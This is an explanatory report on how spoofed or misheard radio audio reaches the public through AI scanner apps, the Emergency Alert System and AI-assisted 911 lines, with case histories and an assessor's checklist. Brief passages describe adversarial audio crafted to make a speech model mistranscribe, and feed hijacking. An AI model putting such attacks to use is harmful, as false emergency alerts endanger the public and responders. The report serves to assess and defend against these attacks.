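# Spoofed audio as an attack path into automated alerting systems

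## How overheard audio becomes a public alert

An automated alerting system turns incoming sound into a warning to the public or to emergency responders, with little or no human checking. In the United States, radio and television stations run equipment that picks up official warnings from other stations and repeats them on air. Scanner apps, a newer kind of system, use AI to transcribe public-safety radio and send alerts to users' phones based on the transcripts. Emergency call centres have also begun to use speech recognition on their phone lines, and some let an AI answer calls.

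All of these systems depend on an open channel, meaning a radio frequency, broadcast, stream or phone line that outsiders can listen to, speak on, or both. Openness has benefits. *Utilizing Emergency Management Audio Messages for Traffic Incident Management Performance Measures* (Gartner, Vajpayee and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that follows emergency radio along 71 miles of interstate in Indiana. When a tractor-trailer caught fire there in June 2025, the prototype captured the details well before the state's traffic managers knew of the fire.

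A channel that outsiders can speak on can also carry spoofed audio, which is sound sent to pass for a genuine message from someone else. It may be a live impersonation, a synthetic voice (computer-generated speech, which can copy a real person), or a replay, which is a genuine recording that someone sends again when its message is no longer true.

### One radio message, step by step

A minute or two after a dispatcher sends a fire engine to a crash, a stranger's phone can buzz with an alert about it. Three openly documented systems show what can happen in between. *Building an Incident Map with Deep SDR* (2026), a hobbyist's account, summarizes the steps as "capture > transcribe > structure > group > visualize". Reid's *Blotter* describes a public map that draws on 24 police and fire feeds in 21 US metropolitan areas and takes about two minutes to turn a dispatch call into a map pin. The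 third system, the Indiana prototype, sends its alerts by email.

The dispatcher's voice goes out by radio, and any suitable receiver in range can pick it up unless the agency encrypts the channel. In Longmont, Colorado, the police encrypt their radio but the fire department does not, according to Firehouse's *AI-Powered Alert Apps Issue Inaccurate Incident Notifications in CO*. The alerting software assumes that any audio on a channel comes from the agency the channel is named for. This assumption can be wrong even without an attacker. Gartner and colleagues warn that on older radio systems, one county's traffic can bleed into a neighbour's channel and look local.

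Some networks attach an identifying number to each transmitting radio. According to Broadcastify, a company that collects radio audio from volunteers and streams it online, these numbers typically exist only on trunked systems, where a controller assigns shared frequencies to groups of users as needed. Conventional channels, which each use one fixed frequency, usually lack them. The number identifies the radio, not the person using it.

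Volunteers then put the audio on the internet. Broadcastify lists 7,017 live feeds and 1,051 nodes, its term for receivers that upload each transmission as a separate file. A volunteer applies to host a node, sets up the hardware and keeps it running. The company restricts public access to some "sensitive" channels, such as police tactical traffic, and discards duplicates. According to Broadcastify's *Live Ingest Platform*, about 31% of the 5.5 million uploads attempted in one 24-hour period were copies of calls the company already had, presumably because neighbouring receivers had caught the same transmission. Several copies of a call are decent evidence that somebody transmitted it, but they don't show who did.

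In December 2025 the forum user iceman977th opened a discussion, *CrimeRadar*, in which volunteer feed providers objected that the popular scanner app CrimeRadar and the news app NewsBreak were building alerts on audio the volunteers supplied for free. One complained that the apps were treating safety training as real events. The person speaking, the volunteer who uploads the audio and the company that publishes the alert may never have dealt with one another.

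A speech model then turns the file into text. All three documented systems use Whisper, an OpenAI model that people can run on their own computers. Researchers score such models by word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

N is the number of words in a human's transcript, and S, D and I count the words that the model substituted, dropped or inserted. Gartner and colleagues transcribed 2,907 recordings by hand for comparison. The Turbo version of Whisper had a mean error rate of 0.717 over all transmissions and 0.332 for those of more than 20 words, so even the longer messages contained about one error for every three words. An average is a poor guide to safety because a transcript can be mostly right but get the one crucial word wrong, as in their example of "fire" turning into "tire".

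Reid strips out silence before transcription, because Whisper tends to fill it with plausible dispatch talk that nobody spoke. He also supplies local vocabulary for each city so that Chicago's Madison Street is not transcribed as a person's name. In Indiana, the model's confidence score helped to separate speech from static. These measures address only whether the sound is intelligible, so they would not catch a false message in a clear voice.

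Each system then has to identify incidents in the transcribed text. The Indiana prototype uses a fixed rule, sending a notification if a transcript mentions both the interstate and some kind of incident, with or without a location. The other two builders pass the text to a large language model. In *Building an Incident Map with Deep SDR*, the model assigns a category, such as fire, medical or police, and writes a summary. Reid's version summarises the transcript and the radio traffic around it in one sentence of at most 30 words. The surrounding traffic matters because transmissions about a single emergency can be scattered over an hour. Grouping them is hard, and the hobbyist is not satisfied with the results. A summary is therefore reliable only if the transcript is right and the neighbouring messages concern the same event.

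The strictest checks in the chain happen when the incident is placed on a map. Reid's software searches the text for addresses and junctions, discards call signs and police divisions that resemble place names, and sends the rest to a Google service for coordinates. It keeps a result only if it is a road location inside the area the feed covers, so "Madison and State" on a Chicago channel is not mapped to Madison, Wisconsin. CrimeRadar also verifies addresses automatically, a spokesperson told the Athol Daily News in 2026. Verifying that a junction exists does not show that a crash happened there.

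The last step is the notification. Blotter, as Reid describes it, stops before this step, at the map. Gartner and colleagues report that 270 alerts in Indiana took about 59 seconds on average to arrive, but they measure from the end of the transmission in one passage and from its beginning in another. That leaves little time for a person to listen, and companies differ on whether anyone should. 404 Media's *Citizen Is Using AI to Generate Crime Alerts With No Human Review* cites three sources who said that the app Citizen sent out AI-written alerts first and staff corrected them afterwards. CrimeRadar's spokesperson said that people review particularly sensitive incidents, such as those involving children. In January 2026, Broadcastify's founder, blantonl, conceded in *Announcing Incident Source and Project Radiant Glow* that the company's new incident service was creating false incidents,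 and added that it was not yet sending alerts. Much of the remaining checking is left to the user. The app's store listing, TownTalk Labs' *CrimeRadar by TownTalk*, warns that the content is "not an official report or verified information".

Neither Reid nor Gartner and colleagues describe a step that checks who was speaking. Source authentication would do this by requiring proof, usually cryptographic, that a message came from the sender it names. Corroboration checks whether the event is real by looking for support from a second, independent source. A traffic camera could provide that support, but a second receiver that caught the same transmission would not be independent. Blotter has something close to corroboration in a panel of related events from other feeds, but a user opens that panel after the pin is already on the map.

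### Coded tones and emergency calls

The Emergency Alert System (EAS), through which US radio, television and cable operators pass on official warnings, does not use speech recognition. In its older part, legacy EAS, stations monitor one another for alerts. Each alert carries audible tones that encode the type of emergency, the area affected and the expiry time. Equipment at each station decodes the tones, and if the area is on a list programmed by the operator, the station retransmits the alert for the next station to pick up. The Federal Communications Commission, which writes the system's rules, calls this a "daisy chain" in *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026). The equipment checks the area code but does not authenticate the upstream station, so a false alert that enters near the top of the chain can in principle travel a long way down it.

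Stations also collect alerts over the internet from a federal platform. These alerts use the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), a data format that can carry a digital signature. FCC rules require stations to transmit the CAP version of an alert where one exists, but also to include the old tones, so the older path stays in use beside the newer one. In June 2026 the commission proposed that stations authenticate every alert before transmitting it. Official alerts on mobile phones come from the same federal platform as data, so that route has no sound to spoof.

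Emergency call centres differ from both because the public is entitled to speak on their open channel, the phone line. Some products only assist the person who answers, such as Motorola Solutions' *Dispatcher Assist Suite*, which gives call takers live transcripts, translations and summaries. Others act on the call. Baldock (2026), in *New AI system set to triage non-emergency police calls*, reported on software that redirects callers to the correct agency. An AI call taker at Lake County 911 in Indiana handled more than 35,000 calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026). In Salt Lake County, an AI assistant would take routine non-emergency calls from 4 December 2026 and trained dispatchers would keep the 911 calls, according to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*.

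It is still a little hard to judge how common this is. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. That figure combines centres already using AI with those only evaluating it.

A call centre has to assume that a caller may be telling the truth. Swatting, a hoax emergency report meant to send armed police to an address, exploits this assumption. The hoax can also reach the other systems, because a dispatcher who believes the caller will repeat the story on the radio, in good faith and in a genuine voice, and a scanner app may then publish it.

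### Four causes of a false alert

A reader of a false alert usually cannot tell what caused it, but anyone trying to prevent the next one needs to know, because a defence against one cause may not work against another.

The simplest cause of a false alert is a false message, which can come from a real or a fake sender. On 30 January 2026, some residents of the Frederick area in Colorado received a notification about a "commercial blaze" downtown, but firefighters had been simulating a fire for training, Firehouse reported. The senders were real and did not mean to mislead anyone. A fake sender would be an outsider who transmits as if from the dispatch desk. In both cases, a human listener can be as wrong as the software because the words describe an emergency. Source authentication would expose the outsider, but it would not have helped in Frederick, and it does not help when a dispatcher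 relays a hoax. Those cases call for corroboration, or for keeping drills off public channels, as the Frederick fire district decided to do.

In a hijacked feed, an intruder takes over the path the sound travels along, for example by breaking into a station's alert equipment and sending a warning from there. FCC rules of June 2026 aim at this threat. Everyone downstream of the break-in receives the false audio, but people listening to the original channel hear nothing unusual, so comparing the two can reveal the fraud. Ordinary computer security is the first defence. Authentication also works if the proof comes from the original sender, because a station that authenticates whatever leaves its own equipment would authenticate the intruder's message too.

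Adversarial audio is sound that someone has altered so that a speech model's transcript differs from what a person hears. For example, the model might transcribe a clip as a shooting when any listener would take it for a routine traffic stop. The attack targets the speech model and misleads the app's users through it, but anyone who plays the clip would hear that the alert is wrong. The defences are to test and harden the model, and to have a person listen before the alert goes out. Legacy EAS has no speech model, so it does not have this problem.

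The fourth cause is transcription error, in which a speech model mistranscribes genuine audio and no attacker is involved. In April 2026 the police chief of Orange, Massachusetts, radioed for a cruiser to check whether someone was at the town hall. CrimeRadar's summary turned the person's name into "shooter at Town Hall", the Athol Daily News reported. Here too, the error starts in the software and then misleads its readers. Better models and local vocabulary reduce such errors, and a person who listens to the clip may catch them. Authentication would not have prevented this one, because the chief really did send the transmission.

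Neither Firehouse nor the Athol Daily News attributes any of the false alerts it reports to an attacker. This is some reason to think accidents are the usual cause, but it does not rule out deliberate attacks. The Orange report spread to social media and prompted police in neighbouring Athol to call about an active shooting. A deliberate falsehood, once published, could spread in the same way, and better transcription would not stop it.

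### An order of work for an assessor

Someone who has to judge one of these systems can save effort by taking the questions in sequence, because each answer narrows the next.

1. List the inputs. Include every channel, stream, phone line and data feed that can lead to an alert, and the people or companies that handle the audio along the way.
2. Ask who can send on each input. An encrypted agency channel, a volunteer's stream and a public phone line need different treatment, and the label on a feed does not settle the matter.
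3. Test the model on genuine audio from the places it will serve. Median confidence scores in Indiana were about 46% at one site and above 51% at two others, and Gartner and colleagues caution that a threshold fit for one may discard valid messages at another. Then test it on adversarial audio.
4. Verify the source wherever the channel offers some proof of origin, and record where it offers none.
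5. Look for anomalies, such as a message that does not fit the channel's usual traffic. This carries most weight on the inputs that failed the previous step.
6. Set the publishing rule: what the system may send on its own, what has to wait for corroboration or a human listener, and how to withdraw an alert that turns out to be false. An operator who cannot authenticate a radio channel can still decide that a report of a shooting on it needs a second source.

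## Checking what an app verifies before it publishes

Scanner app companies seldom publish their rules for sending alerts. False alerts offer some evidence of those rules, because any that reached users must have got past every check the company had at the time. Most of the cases below come from CrimeRadar, and none is known to involve an attacker. The app had more than two million users in late 2025 and as many as 700,000 downloads in one month, according to The Shib Daily's *AI Crime App CrimeRadar Sparks Panic With False Alerts, Company Issues Apology* (2025), which summarised an investigation by BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team.

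### False alerts from genuine radio traffic

In December 2025, a police officer from Bend, Oregon, accidentally set off an emergency alarm at "Shop with a Cop", a charity event where officers take children shopping for toys. The radio traffic included both a "man down" alarm and the name of the event. CrimeRadar's software transcribed the name as "shot with the cop", and users received an alert suggesting that an officer was badly hurt. Residents asked around on social media and local channels before they learned that nothing had happened. Tangermann's *AI Is Mangling Police Radio Chatter, Posting It Online as Ridiculous Misinformation* quotes Sheila Miller of the Bend police as saying, "There's no accountability." Accurate transcription might not have prevented a false report that an officer was down, because the alarm was real radio traffic.

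Two similar errors followed in April 2026. On 10 April someone on a Missouri dispatch channel said "show me out at", a routine phrase for reporting where an officer has stopped. CrimeRadar transcribed it as "shooting at" and reported a shooting at Mount Vernon Elementary School. The local sheriff published the company's explanation in *Statement from CrimeRadar regarding false report at Mt. Vernon Elementary School* (DeLay, 2026). The company apologised and said its system had corrected the alert and stopped sending it as soon as users flagged it. It also said it had strengthened verification "for any incident involving schools and firearms".

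On 27 April, CrimeRadar sent a "shooter at Town Hall" alert for Orange, Massachusetts. It began as a police chief's request to check whether someone was at the building. A CrimeRadar spokesperson told the Athol Daily News that the report had not met the app's "escalation criteria for high-stakes incidents". Neither users nor police had reported it to the company, although two police chiefs had already established by phone that it was false. The newspaper mentions no correction by the app, which displays incidents for only two weeks.

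The Orange alert may have broken a promise CrimeRadar had made within the previous three weeks, to apply a stricter rule to "schools and firearms." If the rule covers only incidents that involve both, it didn't apply to an alert about a shooter at a town hall. If it covers incidents that involve either, it failed. The company's statements don't make clear which reading is correct.

In Columbia, Missouri, the error was in the location. On 9 December 2025 CrimeRadar alerted users that someone had shot a 17-year-old downtown at 7:13 a.m., according to Moyer (2025), in *Columbia Police Department warns of AI dangers following false shooting report*. The police chief, Jill Schlude, said that the app had attributed the shooting to dispatches from Randolph, Jackson and Perry counties, none of which covers Columbia. It also cited a "Genevieve County", which does not exist in Missouri, though Ste.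 Genevieve County does. Schlude corrected the report in a news release that night, according to KBIA's *AI crime app spreads false report of downtown shooting*. CrimeRadar did not immediately answer Moyer's request for comment. Neither article quotes the radio traffic, so it is unclear whether the alert was based on a real event elsewhere.

In a forum discussion about CrimeRadar, one volunteer who supplies audio said the app had made similar mistakes, placing calls in the wrong county and merging separate incidents into one. Another, iceman977th, said that many volunteer feeds carry several channels, so clips from police, fire and ambulance crews follow one another in a single stream, which is a likely cause of the errors. Firehouse reported that in February 2026 the app also published an alert about an apartment fire in Longmont, Colorado, although the linked audio contained no location.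 A rule that compares the place in an alert with the area its audio came from would probably have stopped the Columbia alert, but CrimeRadar either had no such rule or had one that failed.

A training exercise caused the false fire alert in Frederick, Colorado, and exercises have led to false reports elsewhere too. In July 2026, police in Waco, Texas, told residents to verify AI-generated crime alerts after a training exercise led to a false report of an officer shooting (Leh, 2026, *Waco police warn residents about AI-generated crime alerts*). A volunteer in Wright County, Minnesota, wrote in the same forum discussion as iceman977th that drills there had led to two false alerts in one week. A local fire department had to correct them on social media, and the volunteer stopped uploading the channels that crews use for drills.

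In 2019, a team of analysts, some of them former journalists and first responders, decided which incidents went into the Citizen app, a spokesperson said in Mother Jones' *It Creates a Culture of Fear* (2019). By August 2025, according to 404 Media, Citizen was publishing AI alerts before staff reviewed them. In one case the AI had turned "motor vehicle accident" into "murder vehicle accident", and staff sometimes had to remove private details that users had already received. "Speed was the name of the game," one source said. Anyone relying on the 2019 description in 2025 would have credited Citizen with a check it no longer made before publication, so an assessor needs to know when an operator last confirmed its answers.

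### What CrimeRadar says it checks

Besides checking addresses and having people review some sensitive incidents, CrimeRadar puts posts through "additional screening by enhanced AI systems", its spokesperson told the Athol Daily News. The company has not explained what the AI screening compares an alert with. If the screening uses only the transcript, it can flag an implausible sentence but cannot determine whether a plausible one is true.

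CrimeRadar also seems to exclude some channels, though its statements to the press don't mention this. The evidence comes from a forum thread started by Enforcer52, *CrimeRadar has apologized for the distress caused by false crime alerts*. The founder of Broadcastify, which licenses audio to CrimeRadar, wrote there that the app had "taken immediate action to remove sensitive talkgroups" (a talkgroup is a set of radio users who share a conversation on a trunked system). Another member had heard that CrimeRadar now blocked police tactical channels everywhere, and had seen no alerts from them since. The founder claimed first-hand knowledge but has a commercial interest in the app. The member's claim is second-hand, though the lack of alerts is consistent with it.

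The remaining safeguards work only after publication. Users can mark an incident as inaccurate or unreal, and the app removes it automatically after enough negative feedback. If a public agency points out an error, someone at the company updates or removes the post. These measures depend on someone who knows the post is wrong reporting it. That happened at Mount Vernon, though only after what the sheriff called "a small panic", but not in Orange. A man in Park Rapids, Minnesota, says that an "officer assist" call on 28 May 2026 appeared on the app as a sex crime and stayed there for two weeks, according to Ground News' *Minnesota man accuses AI crime app of defamation*. The app displays every incident for two weeks, so the post may have expired.

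CrimeRadar's disclaimers tell users to confirm alerts with official sources, which shifts the work of checking to people who may be busy with real emergencies. The dispatch supervisor in Greenfield, Massachusetts, told the Athol Daily News that calls from residents checking the app can tie up dispatchers, who may not disclose certain details anyway.

The app also lets users play the original transmission, according to its store listing from TownTalk Labs. Playback can help users catch transcription errors. In the Bend recording, the Athol Daily News found the sound murky but could make out the phrase "Shop with a Cop." Playback could do harm when the audio is spoofed or comes from an unannounced drill, because the listener would hear a voice describing the same emergency as the alert.

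In a December 2025 statement to BBC Verify, reproduced by The Shib Daily, CrimeRadar apologized for "any distress or disruption this caused" and blamed "serious transcription issues". It said it had upgraded its audio processing and promised tools for agencies and residents to submit corrections. Four months later, after Mount Vernon, it again said it had updated its audio processing.

### The case for fast alerts

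CrimeRadar's listing shows an average of 4.9 out of 5 from about 50,000 ratings, and the company says users tell it the app gives them peace of mind and helps them avoid incidents. High ratings don't show that the alerts are accurate, since most people never learn whether an alert about a distant street was right. There is more direct evidence from the day of the false apartment fire, when CrimeRadar posted about 60 reports for the Longmont area. Firehouse found accurate ones among them, including a fire beside a highway. In July 2026 the app correctly described a disturbance at a Greenfield shop involving a man with a ski mask and a bread knife, but gave the time as 6:32 p.m. instead of 9:32. The three-hour error matches the difference between US Pacific and Eastern time, so a time-zone fault is the likely cause.

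Speed also matters to public officials. In July 2025 New York City opened an official account on Citizen, which had more than 3 million subscribers in the city, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Expands Public Safety Communications* (2025). A mayoral spokesperson said the account let the administration post updates during a mass shooting on Park Avenue, as reported in AmNews' *Concerned Citizen city partners with crime alert app* (2025). Those posts show the value of a fast route to the public from a known sender, the city, which is different from an AI summary of overheard radio.

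Some people use scanner apps because official information can be slow. The police chief in Orange told the Athol Daily News that residents who see emergency vehicles pass their home expect an immediate explanation. Laura Haas, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, suggested to the same paper that people would have little need for such apps if they trusted officials to inform them promptly. In Columbia, the police chief's news release came out on the night after a morning alert. Having a person check every alert would therefore delay useful information, and for a blocked road or a small fire the check may not be worth the delay. A report of a gunman is different because it can cause panic that hurts people, and armed officers may respond to it.

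### From transcription errors to spoofing

It is tempting to conclude from these cases that anyone with a radio could cause a false alert. The argument needs four premises:

1. The app published a false report of a serious event.
2. No check stopped the report before it reached users.
3. The same checks would be no stricter with a false message spoken clearly.
4. An outsider can get such a message onto a channel that the app follows.

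In the Columbia, Mount Vernon and Orange cases, CrimeRadar published false reports of shootings, which means no check stopped them in time. Whether an outsider can reach the channel depends on the local radio system, so an assessor has to determine that separately for each input. These cases can help test only the premise about clear speech.

A check that works from the transcript alone can't distinguish a transcription error from a lie. If the words "shooter at Town Hall" passed the check as a transcription error, they should also pass when someone says them falsely. Clear speech may even be more likely to get through in an app that discards audio when the speech model's confidence is low. The drills also suggest that an untrue description of an emergency can get through when real people speak it on a real channel.

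The argument weakens if the checks use more than the transcript. For example, an app could compare a message with the radio traffic around it and hold a report of a shooting until responding units come on the air. A real attack on a school would fill the channel within minutes, so an app that waited for that traffic would probably have held the Mount Vernon alert. CrimeRadar apparently did not wait on 10 April 2026, though it may now. Drills are also an imperfect stand-in for an intruder. An exercise can involve many voices, all on the agency's own radios, so it might pass a test that a single strange transmission would fail.

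Companies may also hold back severe reports without telling anyone. CrimeRadar's "escalation criteria" and blocked channels show that it filters some reports in ways outsiders can't inspect. Published errors are a biased sample too, because an alert that a reviewer stopped leaves no public trace, so outsiders can't tell what share of false reports the company catches. Operators have a legitimate reason to keep some of this private, since a detailed list of filters would help people evade them.

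Hidden filters would make any one false message less likely to get through, but false reports of a gunman have gotten through, and an attacker may need to succeed only once. The Orange example deserves the most weight because it came after the company had announced stricter checks. These examples suggest that a clearly spoken false report could probably have passed through CrimeRadar in the spring of 2026. How often it would have passed is unknown, and so is whether the same holds today. The evidence against Citizen is more limited. Accounts of its former practice show that no person reviewed the AI's output before the first notification went out, but they don't show what automatic filters, if any, it had.

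### Deliberate spoofing and the public record

None of the reports on Bend, Columbia, Mount Vernon, Orange, Colorado or Waco describes anyone transmitting a false message to set off an app. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because police and reporters usually establish that the event did not happen, and they can do that without finding out which radio a message came from.

A second alert in Orange shows how little a search of police call records can establish about an alert's cause. On 11 May 2026, CrimeRadar published a summary saying that a crisis hotline had relayed a report of a possible shooting near East Main Street. The police chief searched the department's calls and found no match, the Athol Daily News reported. The search would have had the same result whether the cause was a misplaced call from another town, a faulty summary or a false transmission. Nothing points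 to an attacker, and the first two explanations have many precedents.

In the newest case, police in Delmont, Pennsylvania, warned on 2 December 2026 that the location-sharing app Life360 was sending residents alerts about robberies, assaults and gunfire that had never happened. WPXI's *Delmont residents report getting fake crime alerts in Life360 app, police say* (2026) reports that the police chief did not know how or why the app was producing them. Nobody has established a link to radio or AI.

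A hoax may already have reached CrimeRadar by another route. *CrimeRadar Hit with Legal Threat Over False Sex Crime Label* (Wu), an automated news digest, has a single line about a fake, AI-generated school threat that spread on social media and prompted a CrimeRadar alert about a possible device at Middlebranch. The sourcing is thin, but if it is right, responders most likely took the threat seriously and discussed it on the air, so the hoaxer would not have needed to transmit anything by radio.

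### Questions for the operator

An assessor should ask for records or a demonstration wherever possible, because the phrase "enhanced screening" could describe almost any system. Demonstrations should use recordings and run on a copy of the system that cannot send alerts to the public.

| Question | What a good answer would show |
|---|---|
| Which company runs the app, and who there can stop an alert? | A named person on call at all hours. This is worth asking even of a well-known app: the Athol Daily News names Scoopz as CrimeRadar's creator, while the store listing names TownTalk Labs. |
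| Which reports wait before publication? | Written criteria that cover any report of a shooting, wherever it happens, and a count of the alerts held and released in a recent month. |
| Would the Orange and Mount Vernon alerts go out today? | A run of equivalent transcripts through the current system, in which both stop before publication. |
| What happens if the transcript is correct but the event is false? | A check against something other than the same transmission, such as confirmation from the agency. A second AI reading of the same text would not count. |
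| Must the location fit the source of the audio? | A rule that blocks an alert when the two conflict, as they did in Columbia, or when the audio gives no location. |
| How does the operator learn about drills? | A current list of excluded channels, and a contact through which agencies can announce exercises in advance. |
| Does a human reviewer act before or after users receive the alert? | Timestamps showing that the alert waited, and a rule that it keeps waiting when no reviewer is available. |
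| How does the operator find and correct its errors? | Active comparison with agency records, so that correction does not depend on complaints, and a correction sent to everyone who received the alert. |
| What does the operator keep after a post disappears? | The original audio, its source and time, the transcript and the review decision, kept long enough for an investigator to tell a transcription error from a false transmission. |

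## Finding out who can transmit on a monitored radio channel

A false radio message can fool a scanner app only if the sender can transmit on a channel the app monitors. Police in Chenango County, New York, say a man who belonged to no emergency service did so several times. The Evening Sun's *Sherburne man arrested after allegedly making false “shots fired” call* quotes Norwich police chief Scott Burlison as saying the man broadcast false statements on law enforcement channels, including "shots fired, shots fired". Burlison said the transmissions alarmed both the public and responders, and that the man admitted making them in an interview.

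Norwich police charged him with two counts of obstructing governmental administration. The State Police charged him with making a terrorist threat in connection with an incident in 2021. More charges followed a traffic stop on 31 March 2026, when officers found several radios. The newspaper does not report a court outcome. The investigation began in March 2021 and lasted about five years, although investigators identified him early on.

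Even an operator with full access to its own radio system can mistake a fault for an intruder. At about 7:20 a.m. on 12 March 2025, something interfered for about 12 minutes with the radio system that police in Washington, DC, rely on. In its *OUC Statement on Radio Interference* (2025), the Office of Unified Communications, the city agency responsible for the system, blamed "an unauthorized remote user" and said technicians had blocked the intruder. At 5:02 p.m. the agency corrected itself, saying that its investigation with the FCC had traced the interference to a faulty antenna in a building and found no malice.

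### What each type of radio reveals about the sender

A radio receiver plays any compatible signal, regardless of who sent it. Someone who gives a fire engine's call sign may not be on its crew, and using the right jargon makes them more believable but doesn't prove who they are. How well anyone can verify the speaker's identity depends on the radio system.

An ordinary analogue channel usually carries only the voice, so a listener learns only that someone within range transmitted at that moment. Dispatchers have some protection because they know which crews are on duty and can call a unit back, but an app that only listens can do neither. Aviation voice radio is just as open. *Unauthorised Use of ATC Frequency* (2024), an article in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, notes that the radio has no protection such as encryption.

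On a digital trunked system, the operator can look up which agency holds a radio by its identifying number. But an outsider can copy a valid number, and a stolen radio still sends one. *Cyber Risks to Land Mobile Radio*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists lost or stolen radios and duplicate numbers among the risks to these systems.

On 1 August 2022, Colorado complained to the FCC that someone had cloned a radio's number on the state's digital trunked system. Two days later, agents traced the signal to a house, according to an FCC notice that a forum member, speedway_navigator, reproduced. A state official then sent a test signal, and the radio in the house answered as the clone. The notice does not accuse the radio's owner of sending a false voice message.

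Some trunked systems make a radio prove that it holds a secret key before it can join. Project 25 Technology Interest Group's *Security Triad for P25 LMR* (2025), a presentation on the main digital standard for US public-safety radio, says the standard offers this check only for trunked systems. It says the check "reduces the possibility" of duplicate numbers, but does not claim to rule them out. A Virginia sheriff's office noticed an unauthorised radio trying to authenticate itself to the county's system, according to Pillsbury's *FCC Enforcement Monitor* (2025), a law firm newsletter. A system's operator can see such an attempt, but someone who only listens to the channel can't.

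Encryption scrambles the voice so that only radios with the right key can decode it. If a channel accepts only encrypted traffic, an intelligible message shows that the sender's radio had the key. Many radios may share that key, so the message could have come from any of them, including a stolen one. How a channel described as "encrypted" applies encryption also needs checking, because the Project 25 Technology Interest Group says encryption can be tied to a talkgroup or left to a switch on the radio.

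Agencies often encrypt their radio channels for reasons unrelated to impersonation. One reason the Seattle police gave in their news blog, SPD Blotter (2025), was that suspects have used scanners to evade arrest. Scanner apps usually get only silence from an encrypted channel.

A third-party stream may omit a radio's ID number even when the original signal includes it. A feed that mixes several channels into one audio stream drops the number. A service that stores each transmission separately can keep it, but the app still can't look up who holds the radio or send it a test signal. CNY Signal's *False Call Reported in Maldonais* (2026), a public page built from radio traffic in central New York, is typical. It gives a channel label, a transcript and a signal status of "High Confidence", and attributes the report to a regional communications centre, but it doesn't identify the radio or the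 speaker.

The page also lists the report at 5:26 p.m., four hours after its own publication at 1:26 p.m. the same day. It probably gives one in universal time and the other in local time. Anyone matching the clip with the radio operator's logs would have to resolve this discrepancy first.

| Type of radio | What the system's operator can learn | What usually reaches a third-party app | What remains unproven |
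|---|---|---|---|
| Analogue | Someone within range transmitted, and when | The sound and a channel label | Which radio sent it, and who spoke |
| Digital trunked | The radio's number, and whether an agency holds a radio with that number | The sound, a channel label and sometimes the number | Whether the number is a copy, and who held the radio |
| Encrypted | The sender's radio had the right key; on many systems, also its number | Usually nothing | Which keyholder spoke, and whether the radio was stolen |

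### False transmissions on police and fire radio

Cases like Norwich go back decades. In 2000 the Los Angeles Times' *Radio Hackers Interfering With Police Calls* reported hundreds of rogue broadcasts on Southern California police channels in a single year. Two men in New York City later sent false calls on police radio, according to *FCC Proposes Substantial Fine for Unlicensed Amateur Operation, False Police Call* (2016) and *FCC Proposes Levying Huge Fine on New York Police Radio Jammer*, both from ARRL, the US association for amateur radio. ARRL's *FCC Fines North Carolina Man for Unauthorized and Misleading Public Safety Transmissions* (2019) covered a man who posed as a fire unit. Police Magazine's *Suspects Illegally Using Pennsylvania 911 Frequencies, Officials Say* (2018) reported a burst of impersonations in that state.

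The table leaves out the songs, rants and noises that make up much of the reported interference, because nobody would take them for genuine messages.

| Place and date | False message | Effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brea, California, summer 1999 | A supposed officer warned of shots fired near City Hall | Police evacuated parts of the civic centre and closed streets | The Los Angeles Times mentions no arrest |
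| Near Fresno, California, December 1999 | A supposed officer said a colleague was near death | Several agencies searched for hours, with a helicopter and an aeroplane | The Los Angeles Times mentions no arrest |
| New York City, spring 2016 | An officer needed help | An officer responded | Prison, partly for other offences, and a proposed $23,000 fine, according to ARRL |
| New York City, 2016 | Nine admitted transmissions, with bomb threats, gun crimes and officers in distress | Interference with police communications | Arrest and a proposed fine of $404,166, according to ARRL |
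| Surry County, North Carolina, 17 October 2017 | A supposed fire unit took a call, then cancelled it | No real crew checked a house where a fire alarm had gone off | A $39,278 penalty in August 2019, according to ARRL |
| Cambria County, Pennsylvania, April 2018 | 35 transmissions in two days, some from supposed police and corrections officers | Officials warned of danger to responders and the public | Police Magazine reported a search for suspects |

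The Surry County case differs from the others because the false message called off help. The man promised to attend, then cancelled about four minutes later. In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Fines for Misuse of Public Safety Radio Communications* reported that there was no fire and that he later admitted to both transmissions. An automated alerting system that withdraws its alerts whenever it detects a cancellation would have acted on this one, so an "all clear" deserves as much suspicion as an alarm.

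Legal penalties have not reliably kept offenders off the air. The man behind the nine New York transmissions never answered the FCC's notice, and the commission imposed the full fine in October 2017 (ARRL, *FCC Affirms Huge Fine in New York Interference Case*, 2017). In June 2023, the FCC sent a warning to a man in Utica, New York, after Herkimer County complained of unauthorised transmissions on a police dispatch channel (FCC, *Notice of Unlicensed Operation and Notification of Harmful Interference*, 2023).

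State police arrested the same man in November 2025, alleging that he had made violent and racist threats over a police channel in the county, according to *Utica man arrested for threats over police radio* (2025). He faces a felony charge of making a terroristic threat and two misdemeanours. If the police are right, the warning did not secure the channel. An assessor who learns that the authorities have dealt with an intruder should ask whether the transmissions have stopped.

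An unauthorised transmitter can also send a true message. In July 2025, FCC agents traced interference on a Pittsburgh-area emergency channel to a private radio that was repeating the channel's own traffic. The FCC's *Notice of Unlicensed Operation and Notification of Harmful Interference* (2026) treats this as unlicensed operation and does not accuse the owner of fabricating messages. Pillsbury reported that a signal booster in a Texas apartment building disrupted a city's public-safety radio. Together with the Washington antenna, these cases are a good reason to record "unauthorised" and "false" as separate findings in incident logs.

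### False instructions in the air and false distress calls at sea

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority counted three cases of people giving pilots false instructions or broadcasting fake distress calls in 1998, 18 in 1999, and 20 in roughly the first eight months of 2000, according to ABC News' *Hackers Attack Air Traffic Control* (2000). Pilots recognised the false instructions every time. These counts can't include fakes that nobody noticed, though a controller would probably have noticed an aircraft that obeyed a false instruction.

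The same problem appeared in Melbourne in late 2016. Police and the air navigation provider confirmed 15 incidents (AirlineRatings, *Australian police seek hoax air traffic controller*). One plane aborted its landing (The New Daily, *Hoax calls forced plane to abort Melbourne Airport landing*, 2016). Authorities then told airlines, pilots and controllers to ignore the hoax caller's instructions.

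Some other broadcasts in the series did not affect operations, according to *Unlawful communications, Melbourne area, Victoria, September to November 2016*, a report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau. One was a false in-flight emergency call on 3 November, which flight crews answered without getting a reply. Others imitated cockpit warning sounds.

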